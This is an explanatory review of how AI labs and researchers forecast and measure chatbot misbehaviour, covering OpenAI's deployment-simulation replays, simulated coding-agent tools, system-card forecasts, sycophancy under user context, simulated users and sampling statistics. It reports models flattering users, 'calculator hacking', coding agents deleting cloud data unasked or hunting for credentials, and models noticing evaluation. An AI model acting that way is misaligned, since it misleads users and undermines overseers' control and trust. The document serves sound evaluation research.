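A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by having GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations, which gives r_c(5.4 → 5.4). If the replay were a perfect copy of the product, this would equal the real rate apart from chance. Any further gap between it and the original forecast comes from the prefixes. The two ratios multiply:

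r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

Suppose the real rate of some misbehaviour is 20 per 100,000. The replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes gives 10, and the replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes gives 15. The first replay gives 0.5 times the real rate and the second gives 1.5 times the first, so the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate. The forecast is off by a factor of 1.33, while the replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes is off by a factor of 2. The forecast is closer because its two errors partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

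The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The old prefixes alone would have caused an error of about 2.5 at worst. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was running the model through different software from the live service, which they have since changed. That would be good news, because engineers can fix the replay environment, even though they can't stop users' habits from changing.

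Users' habits still matter. While a single model was deployed, the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than they typically changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt rather than from users. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long period to cover more situations, but now think the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

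### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Conversations are hardest to replay when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs or contact other services. The recorded results may not fit the new model's calls, and running those calls on live systems is too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

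They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, its coding agent. At first the invented responses were easy to spot, so the researchers gave the simulating model more to work from:

- It could read the original session. If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including a failed connection. Such failures are worth keeping because they often lead to misbehaviour.
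- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, and could run commands there to see what they returned.
- It could look up responses to similar calls in other sessions.
- It could read from network services without changing anything on them.

To check how realistic the replays were, they showed GPT-5.4 two endings of the same session, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. When the replay used none of these aids, GPT-5.4 picked the replayed ending 11.6% of the time. When it used all of them, GPT-5.4 picked the replayed ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

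This shows that one judge could no longer tell the endings apart after the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn. A better judge might still see a difference. Forecasting depends more on whether the replay produces the right amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4's rates of misalignment when replaying its own sessions as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The test also covered only sessions for which OpenAI had a full record of the code, and sessions that depend on things outside the code may be harder to simulate.

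### Forecasts in system cards

Deployment simulation grew out of work that Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described in December 2025 as "production evaluations". The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that earlier work's misalignment categories. OpenAI then began including estimates from replayed conversations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

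OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls these estimates experimental and warns that some have significant biases. OpenAI could see the biases by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself and comparing the results with the real rates. It claimed only that the earlier research had been able to predict whether a rate would rise very significantly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) cites the June study as support. It forecasts, for example, that graders would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, as harassment. It also reports the error from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, which readers can use to judge the forecasts before real data on the new model exist. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content,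 but it could not explain several of those for misaligned behaviour.

To forecast changes, OpenAI compared two simulations, r_c(5.6 Sol → 5.5) and r_c(5.5 → 5.5), instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic. The replay's bias cancels out of this comparison only if it affects both models equally, for example by halving both rates. The method allowed OpenAI to report fairly small changes, such as a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. But the bias may differ between models. OpenAI had suspected in April that removing personal details from the prefixes produced false alarms about fabricated facts, and that this might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. Even a slight difference in bias could account for a 10% change, which is small compared with the typical replay error of a factor of 1.5.

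The statistical threshold was also lenient. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one at least that large up to 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would count as significant on average. The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking should also be treated with some caution, because the GPT-5.4 simulation had found almost none either. The replay has improved since then, but only the real rate can show whether the finding is correct.

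OpenAI should next have checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. It reports that it could not do this fairly because it had changed the simulation so much that the new measurements were no longer comparable with the old forecasts. Here, improving the method conflicted with tracking its accuracy. One solution would be to keep running the old simulation alongside the new one until its forecasts have been checked.

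The card also includes a forecast for coding agents inside OpenAI, which could be compared with some real use. The monitor graded each session from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In replayed sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When staff began using the new model, OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in their real sessions.

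OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, forecasts behaviour for coding inside the company, but its safety and alignment chapters contain no such forecast for ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor gave a grade of 3 or higher to 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Despite the overall fall, there was a rise in at least one category, as Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. The simulated endings were also easier to spot than in the June study. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook them for the real ones 42.6% of the time, though it may have been a better judge than GPT-5.4.

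## What weeks of history add to a single conversation

In its forecasts, OpenAI counts bad replies one at a time. A grader can recognise an invented tool result in a single reply, but some problems only appear when a tester follows one person for days or weeks. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who, over a 300-hour conversation, came to believe he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. A grader who read one encouraging reply from the middle of that conversation might have found nothing wrong with it.

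As a conversation history grows, text accumulates in the model's input or in the memory profile, and either can change the next reply. Users also develop habits in how they address the chatbot. Some effects on users, such as loneliness, may never appear in the transcript.

### The same question with and without a history

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of a history by keeping the question constant and changing what came before it. They took ten posts from the Reddit forum described earlier, all from people readers had judged to be in the wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as everyday dilemmas that any student might describe, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Five models answered in at most 75 words, and GPT-4o judged the answers by the original test's standard, which counts an answer as sycophantic if it finds no fault with the user. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o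 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

The models answered each dilemma in four settings:

- with nothing before it;
- after synthetic conversations, which were unrelated ChatGPT-generated chats about facts and writing tasks, joined together until they were as long as one student's history;
- after a student's real two-week history with GPT 4.1 Mini;
- with a memory profile that summarised the same history, and an instruction to personalise the reply.

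Each model answered each dilemma three times for each of the 38 histories, for up to 1,140 answers per model in each setting with context. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points when the model had the real history or the profile.

| | No context | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
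| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A test without context would have ranked Gemini the least sycophantic of the five, but with a memory profile, it suggested no fault in roughly three quarters of its answers.

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the information about the user. Every profile came with that instruction, so their design can't separate the two effects. They could have tested this by giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile.

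The synthetic conversations served as a control because they contained nothing about the user. They still raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In GPT 4.1 Mini, this unrelated text had about the same effect as the student's real history. Without the control, that model's increase in sycophancy could easily have been attributed to the information it had about the user.

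Some of these numbers are shaky. Llama produced gibberish after 38% of the real histories and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers excluded these, so its results describe only the histories it answered coherently. The changes also come from a regression with separate adjustments for men and for liberals, so strictly they are estimates for the students who were neither, and there were only eight. None of the adjustments was statistically significant, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference. Ten dilemmas are also a small sample of the situations in which people ask for advice, and Brunswik accused psychologists of the same mistake.

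In the students' survey about political explanations, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, each explained one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. The students saw an explanation written with their conversation history next to one written without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views.

Having the history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations did shift when the model could work out the student's politics from it. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at their views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model declined to guess.

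The students rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that context often changes what users perceive. But some of the differences in ratings may be due to chance, because the models' replies vary from one attempt to the next and no student compared two explanations that were both written without a history.

### What in the context makes models agree

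Agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with one of 953 invented users, and gave them to 14 models with different kinds of context.

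A one-paragraph profile of the right user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user made little difference, which suggests that a profile's content matters and not just its presence. The student study did not include this comparison. However, the researchers had written each message for a particular user, so the right profile may have made the message more persuasive as well as more personal.

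Conversations had a smaller effect. A 32,000-token conversation with an invented user raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that user was not the person now asking. An equally long series of math, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

That last result seems to conflict with the rise that Jain and colleagues found after synthetic conversations. But the two teams used different models, messages and definitions of sycophancy. Their neutral text also differed, since one set was purely technical and the other included writing tasks. It is too early to conclude that long context in general makes models more agreeable.

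Jain and colleagues expect that histories longer than two weeks would produce stronger mirroring, but there is some evidence against assuming this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the profile added only 3.87 points, instead of 6.97, when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated it from the message. The effect of user information may therefore depend on where it sits in the model's input as well as how much there is. Both teams also measured sensitivity, not how often flattery occurs. The students never asked for help with those ten dilemmas, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test.

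### How users settle into habits

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the users' side of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 presumed users. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it. In "please help me write a story about a dragon", the story is the task and "please help me" is the wording.

Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, at a steady rate of about 0.65 per conversation, but the number of different wordings they used grew only logarithmically. The fitted curves imply about 14 kinds of task after 20 conversations, but only three or four wordings. Early choices of wording tended to last. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

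As the users gained experience, each settled into their own style instead of becoming more like the others. The differences between people stayed larger than the differences between one person's successive messages.

These habits loosened when the model changed. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages differed from each other. The new model may not have caused the change, because these people chose to switch, perhaps because they had new things to try. The data also come from 2023 and 2024 and identify people by hashed internet addresses, which are unreliable for that purpose.

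The finding is still relevant to replay, because messages from settled users of an old model may not show how people will use a new one in the first weeks after its release, when they are experimenting. Messages from those weeks may also be a poor guide to later use. A tester could tell a newcomer's experiments from a regular user's routine only if the history linked each message to a person and a date.

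### Effects outside the transcript

Researchers have to ask people to find out whether a chatbot makes them lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

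The study's results show how misleading it could be to grade replies one at a time. An automated classifier labeled 47% of the text chatbot's messages empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The text chatbot also reminded people more often to look after themselves and to value human company. Yet for the same amount of daily use, people who used text ended the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than those who used either voice.

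This comparison adjusts for time spent chatting, which partly undoes the benefit of random assignment because the version people received affected how long they chatted. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35. The advantages of voice also disappeared among heavy users.

The study's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end, even allowing for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so a difficult month could have caused both the loneliness and the chatting. Loneliness also fell slightly across all participants. Fang and colleagues don't credit the chatbot with this, because they had no comparison group without a chatbot and the time of year could explain it.

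### Differences between people and changes within a person

The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness comes from comparing different people. Someone worried about their own use would want to know whether they will feel lonelier this week than last week if they chat more. The two relationships may even run in opposite directions. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

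Researchers with repeated measurements can estimate the two relations separately. If x is how many minutes person i chats on day t, and y is their loneliness that day, they can fit

y(i,t) = a + b × x̄(i) + w × [x(i,t) − x̄(i)] + error

where x̄(i) is the person's average over all days. The coefficient b compares people who chat a lot with people who chat little, and w compares a person's heavy days with their light ones. Even w does not prove cause, since a lonely evening may lead to more chatting.

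Fisher and colleagues tested how much the two kinds of relation differ. In one of their six samples, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers correlated fear with avoiding activities, both across each person's reports and across all the people at each moment. The average correlation was 0.23 within people and 0.46 between them. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability* reports similar gaps for depressed mood and worry, but in several other samples the link between good and bad moods was about the same at both levels. Overall, the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons.

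An average can also hide how much people differ. The within-person correlations between fear and avoidance had a standard deviation of 0.23, whereas chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 0.08 with about 130 reports per person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that a few people were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar described this problem theoretically. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, he and Campbell argue that analyses of differences between people apply to individuals only under strict conditions, which psychological processes rarely meet. A process that meets them is called ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that it must be stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning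 they are the same for everyone. The WildChat users' wording meets neither condition, since it changed over their first conversations and each person settled into a different style.

Comparisons between people are still useful, and Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) note in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that they provided most of the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In a reply to Fisher and colleagues, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried argue that random assignment can justify conclusions about the average effect within a person if the effect is stable over time. In the chatbot study, this argument supports conclusions about voice and topic much better than conclusions about hours of use.

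Alignment testers can study how a model's answers change as one user's history grows by cutting the history off after three, seven and fourteen days and asking the model the same question each time. Jain and colleagues compared complete histories with none, so they measured the average effect of having a history, not how flattery develops as it grows. Comparing students who have long histories with students who have short ones would be a poor substitute, because people who send 277 queries in two weeks probably differ in many ways from people who send 14.

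### How much information 3,420 queries contain

The 38 students sent about 3,420 queries in total. These are far less useful for estimating how often a model misbehaves than they would be if each came from a different person, because one person's queries resemble each other. For example, a student who spends two weeks debugging the same program sends many similar prompts.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. At 0, two replies to the same person are no more alike than replies to two strangers, and at 1 all replies to the same person are identical in the respect being measured. If each person contributes m queries, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

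design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 90 queries per user and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.1 = 9.9, so the 3,420 queries are equivalent to about 345 independent ones (3,420 / 9.9). For a misbehaviour that occurs in 10% of replies, the margin of error would be about ±3.2 percentage points, whereas treating all the queries as independent would give ±1.0.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true figure would vary with the behaviour. At 0.01, the same queries would count as about 1,810 independent ones. The students also sent very unequal numbers of queries, and a standard adjustment for the spread that Jain and colleagues report reduces the 345 to about 244.

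Collecting more queries from the same people does little to improve an estimate of a rate. If the 38 students had sent 180 queries each instead of 90, the total would have doubled to 6,840, but the effective sample size would have risen only from 345 to about 362. Recruiting another 38 students to send 90 each would also have produced 6,840 queries, but with an effective sample size of about 691. A study that aims to estimate a rate should therefore recruit more people, while a longer study is useful for observing change within people.

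Jain and colleagues accounted for clustering by calculating standard errors with the student as the unit. Treating all 1,140 answers in a setting as independent would have produced too many significant results. Clustering matters less when two models answer the same histories, because a student whose questions invite flattery will tend to raise both models' rates.

### When the next recorded message no longer fits

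When a new model is tested on an old history, the user's recorded messages may not fit its replies after the first one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell their sister that they will miss her wedding. The old model drafts a message, and the user writes back, "Make it warmer." If the new model asks why they can't go instead of writing a draft, "Make it warmer" no longer makes sense. Even if the new model does write a draft, that draft may already be warm. With each further turn, the recorded messages differ more from what the user would have said to the new model.

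The simplest solution is to stop after one reply. OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, and the two sycophancy studies also graded a single reply after a fixed context. A tester can repeat the procedure at many points in a history, as long as the new model starts from the recorded text each time. Every user message is then genuine, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In the student study, the old model was GPT 4.1 Mini, the most sycophantic of the five models without context. The others may have become more flattering partly by imitating it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might not hold for histories written with another model.

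A one-reply test can show whether a new model flatters a user who already overestimates a discovery, but not whether that model would have encouraged the belief in the first place.

Another solution is to have a language model play the user and respond to the new model. *SimulatorArena* (2025) defends this as an effective and cheap substitute for real users, while accepting that real users remain the gold standard. But most language models have been trained as assistants, and they tend to write like assistants even when playing a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that they write cooperative, well-structured messages, whereas real users are often indirect and inconsistent.

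The differences are visible in simple counts. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares real WildChat conversations with several kinds of simulation:

| | Turns per conversation | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 113 |
| Model told to play a person with a goal | 7.85 | 75 |
| Model given a scenario | 8.62 | 68 |
| Model given a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 92 |
| Model fine-tuned to write as a user | 3.55 | 86 |

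The length limit nearly corrected the number of turns, but the messages were still too short. Matching real users on one measure does not guarantee a match on others, and the qualities that matter for alignment are harder to measure than message length.

Two studies had real people and simulated users take on the same customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely became frustrated, so the AI agents serving them succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulators also gave the agents more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks,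 but underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

An overly cooperative simulated user is a particular problem in a test of sycophancy, because the result depends heavily on whether the user argues, gives way or leaves. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studies this problem. Training simulators on real conversations seems to help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human data did better on tasks from real chats than assistants trained with role-playing models. But a simulator that is good for training is not necessarily accurate enough to measure how often a behavior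 occurs. These comparisons also cover only single conversations or tasks. To simulate two weeks of conversations, a model would have to invent what happened to the user between chats, including whether they followed the advice and how it turned out.

A live trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning real people to different models. Each person responds to the model they were assigned, so the conversations stay coherent, and researchers can survey the participants, as Fang and colleagues did. Of these methods, only a live trial can show how a new model affects people over several weeks.

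It is also slow and expensive, and it exposes people to a model whose faults the researchers don't yet know. It doesn't suit rare misbehaviour either. The four-week study collected a little over 300,000 messages. Even if the model had written all of them, calculator hacking at GPT-5.4's rate would have appeared only about 106 times, or about 12 times in each of the nine groups.

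## Choosing which moments to sample

A commercial chatbot writes far more replies than anyone can grade, so testers have to choose a sample. Their choice determines what the resulting rate describes, which could be the average reply, the average user, one busy week, or the conversations that someone chose to report. Psychologists who use experience sampling make the same choice when they decide when to interrupt a participant.

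### Three schedules

In signal-contingent sampling, a phone prompts the participant at moments they can't predict. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment in autism research* points out that fully random timing could put all of a day's prompts in the morning, so researchers usually pick a random moment within each block of the day, as Larson and Csikszentmihalyi did. Every waking moment is then about equally likely to be sampled, so the answers estimate how people usually feel and how they divide their time. Brief events rarely turn up. Someone who spends four hours at a desk and four minutes arguing is 60 times as likely to get a prompt at the desk as during the argument.

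In interval-contingent sampling, participants report at set times, such as every evening. This suits anything that varies with the time of day. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention*, a review of research on depression, found this method especially in studies of the hormones cortisol and melatonin, where timing has to be precise. The risk is that people are always in the same situation when they report. *Stress Detection Using Experience Sampling* gives the example of a study that samples at nine o'clock and only ever observes people at work.

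In event-contingent sampling, participants fill in a report whenever a particular event happens, such as smoking a cigarette. Researchers can use the reports to estimate how often the event occurs and what it is like, even if it is so rare that random prompts would nearly always miss it. But participants have to notice the event and bother to report it. If no report arrives, researchers can't tell whether nothing happened or the participant chose not to reply, a difficulty that *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents* describes.

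The choice between random prompts and event reports doesn't always matter. Himmelstein (2018), in *A Comparison of Signal Contingencies and Response Formats in Ambulatory Assessment*, compared the two for recording how people behave towards each other and found equivalent results. That finding may not apply to a chatbot's subtly flattering replies, which are infrequent and easy to overlook, unlike social encounters.

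Each schedule has a counterpart in chat records. Drawing turns at random from the log resembles signal-contingent sampling, except that it samples messages instead of minutes, so a user who sends 40 short messages in an hour gets 40 times the weight of one who spends the hour thinking about a single reply. Taking every conversation from a fixed period resembles interval-contingent sampling and shares its weakness. A sample from 9 to 10 a.m. London time would contain a lot of British office work but very little from California, where it is the middle of the night. Selecting conversations that users reported or an automated filter flagged resembles event-contingent sampling.

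### What it costs to ask

Psychologists have to limit how often they prompt people, because answering each prompt takes effort and tired participants may stop responding or answer carelessly. Several teams have run experiments to find out how much they can ask of participants.

In the Belgian study described earlier, Eisele and colleagues varied the number of prompts and the number of questions together. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) tested the two separately in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*. They prompted 313 German students either three or nine times a day for a week, then gave another 282 students either 33 or 82 questions, three times a day for two weeks. In both papers, students rated the burden on a seven-point scale.

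| | Change | Burden | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | 30 to 60 questions | up 0.62 points | 89% to 84% |
| Eisele and colleagues | 3 to 6 or 9 prompts a day | no significant change | no significant change |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 3 to 9 prompts a day | 2.01 to 2.56 | 71% to 68%, not significant |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 33 to 82 questions | 2.40 to 2.51, not significant | 75% to 72%, not significant |

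The 89% and 84% are estimates for women who received three prompts a day. Eisele and colleagues concluded that long questionnaires, but not frequent prompts, do harm. The later experiments seem to show the reverse for burden, since people were annoyed by more prompts but not by more questions.

Pay may explain the disagreement over frequency. Eisele and colleagues paid students 40 euros for three prompts a day and 80 for nine, which could have made up for the extra interruptions, whereas Hasselhorn and colleagues offered both groups the same amount. Even so, the only two students who dropped out of Eisele and colleagues' two-week Belgian study were both in the group that got nine prompts a day with 60 questions each, and both blamed the time it took.

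Hasselhorn and colleagues suggest that different deadlines may explain why the two papers reached different conclusions about questionnaire length. The Belgian students had 90 seconds to respond to a random beep, while Hasselhorn's students had 45 minutes to respond to a message that came at the same times each day. The longer Belgian questionnaire also asked about stressful situations, which may have made it more unpleasant. The papers' results on answered prompts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The estimated falls were five points and three points, and only the five-point fall was statistically significant.

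Hasselhorn and colleagues also found that the longer questionnaire, with 82 questions, reduced data quality in ways that a count of answered prompts would miss. Students who received it reported moods that varied less from one report to the next, with a within-person variance of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for students with the short one. The link between being outgoing and being in a good mood was also weaker. The mood questions came near the end, when students may have been answering more mechanically.

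When schedules are lighter, researchers seem to have some freedom in how they design them. Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed 411 American adults for 28 days and randomly varied whether they got 15 or 25 questions, two or four times a day, at random or fixed times. Participants completed 83.8% of the questionnaires on average, and none of these choices significantly affected completion. Here, too, people with more prompts could earn more (up to $112, compared with $56).

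The safest reading is that researchers should keep each questionnaire short, and can ask fairly often if they pay for the trouble.

### What changes when the service keeps the log

Most of this trade-off disappears for chat transcripts. The service records every message anyway, so collecting more of them takes no extra effort from the user. Testers can also choose the sampling schedule after the conversations have taken place. A psychologist who prompted people at random last month can't go back and ask about every quarrel, but a tester with a complete log can draw random turns from a two-week period, then all its Monday mornings, then every conversation in which the user complained.

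Participants' effort matters again when researchers want information that the transcript lacks, such as whether the user believed the advice or acted on it. The burden experiments then apply directly, and their results support asking a question or two after some conversations rather than giving a long survey every evening. Eisele and colleagues describe a pilot study of 33 people that went furthest in shortening the questionnaire. Participants who answered one question at a time on a smartwatch responded more often and reported fewer distractions than those who answered six at a time on a phone. The groups differed in device and prompt frequency as well as questionnaire length, so the result is only suggestive.

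Good timing can also improve response rates and accuracy. Van Berkel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy*, had 20 people answer questions about their phone use for three weeks and checked the answers against the phones' logs. People answered more often and more accurately when the questions appeared as they unlocked their phones than when the questions came at random or regular times. A question at the end of a chat has a similar advantage, because the user is already at the screen and the conversation is fresh. But it would miss users who close the window in irritation, who may have had the worst conversations.

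Passive logging shifts the main burden from the user to the grader. Williams and colleagues ran their grading model at a high-effort setting, and checking its labels by hand takes even longer. Testers therefore still have to sample, but they can design the sample to meet statistical needs rather than to suit participants' patience.

### Conversations that users choose to report

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes an event-contingent system for chatbots, a browser extension that sits beside ChatGPT. Users who want to report a conversation paste in a link to it, describe what they were trying to do and how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers then retrieve the full transcript.

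In a two-week pilot, 26 college students used ChatGPT as they normally would and reported conversations they thought worth reflecting on, good or bad. The researchers encouraged them to submit at least one a day and asked them to leave out anything sensitive. The students submitted 206 reports, just over half as many as one a day would have produced. The researchers could analyse 194, because the links to the other transcripts no longer worked.

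A conversation counted as a failure only if the student's rating or comments showed that it had not met the student's goal. This definition is broader than misalignment, since it includes cases where the AI tried to help but couldn't. Of the 194 conversations, 45 failed (about 23%), even though average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. Conversations in which the student had to follow up failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange.

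The reports contain information that random turns would not. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked productive, and a grader working from it alone could easily have passed it, but the student wrote in a note that about a tenth of what the model had told them was inaccurate.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the 23% is not a failure rate for students' use of ChatGPT. Estimating the true rate requires knowing how readily students report each kind of conversation. If they were five times as likely to report a failure as a success, 23% of reports would correspond to about 6% of conversations. If they were half as likely, perhaps because failures are tiresome to write up, it would correspond to about 38%. Both estimates omit errors that nobody noticed. The researchers found only seven conversations with factual errors and treat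 that as a minimum.

They suggest adding a mode that automatically captures a random fraction of conversations. Comparing these with the conversations people report would give a failure rate and show which failures go unreported. The reports would still be useful because they explain what went wrong.

### Counting replies or counting people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety are light users who send 10 messages each, and 1% of the replies they get are bad. The other ten are heavy users who send 410 messages each, and 5% of the replies they get are bad.

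The light users receive 900 replies, 9 of them bad. The heavy users receive 4,100, of which 205 are bad. Of all 5,000 replies, 214 are bad, so the rate per turn is 4.3%. The rate per user is the average of the 100 people's own rates:

(90 × 1% + 10 × 5%) / 100 = 1.4%

Both figures are correct, though one is three times the other. The rate per turn mostly reflects the ten heavy users, because they receive 82% of the replies. A regulator might be more interested in how many users get at least one bad reply. If bad replies occur independently, about 19 of the 100 users will, including all ten heavy users and about one in ten of the light ones.

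The rate per turn is right for estimating how many bad replies a model will produce in total, but the rate per user better describes a typical person's experience. Neither is enough when harm builds up with use, as it may for someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion over hundreds of hours. Testers should also report how the rate varies with use, because an average of 1.4% doesn't show that for ten people, one reply in twenty is bad.

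Deployment simulation samples turns, so its forecasts describe the average reply, and heavy ChatGPT users influence them more. To estimate the rate for the average user, a tester could pick people at random and take one turn from each, or sample turns as before and divide each turn's weight by the number of turns that person sent. Both methods require knowing which turns came from the same person. Williams and colleagues could not have used either, because OpenAI had removed account identifiers from the conversations they worked with.

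Researchers can also sample by conversation. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, they picked 100,000 conversations at random and had the new models rewrite the last reply in each. This method gives a chat with one exchange the same weight as a chat with fifty, and it samples every user just as they are leaving, whether satisfied or fed up. Some of the difference between their WildChat estimates and real ChatGPT use may be due to this sampling method rather than the age of the chats.

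### When a sample contains no bad replies

Imagine that testers grade 100,000 random replies and find no case of some misbehaviour. If its true rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − r)^100,000

This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 100,000, so the testers can say only that, with 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than 0.003%. The same reasoning gives a limit of roughly 3/N for any sample of N replies that contains no bad ones. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a rate of 0.003% would mean 3,000 bad ones.

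Even this limit assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. The limit also assumes that replies are independent, but replies to the same person are not.

The prediction about new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 had almost the same limit, although a clean sample of 700,000 conversations would normally support a limit of about 0.0004%. The limit was about seven times weaker because Williams and colleagues were looking for unknown behaviours, so they required ten examples instead of one and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

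To rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million replies, testers would need to grade about 30 million replies and find no failures. Few can grade that many, so testers may be tempted to sample moments where failures are likely.

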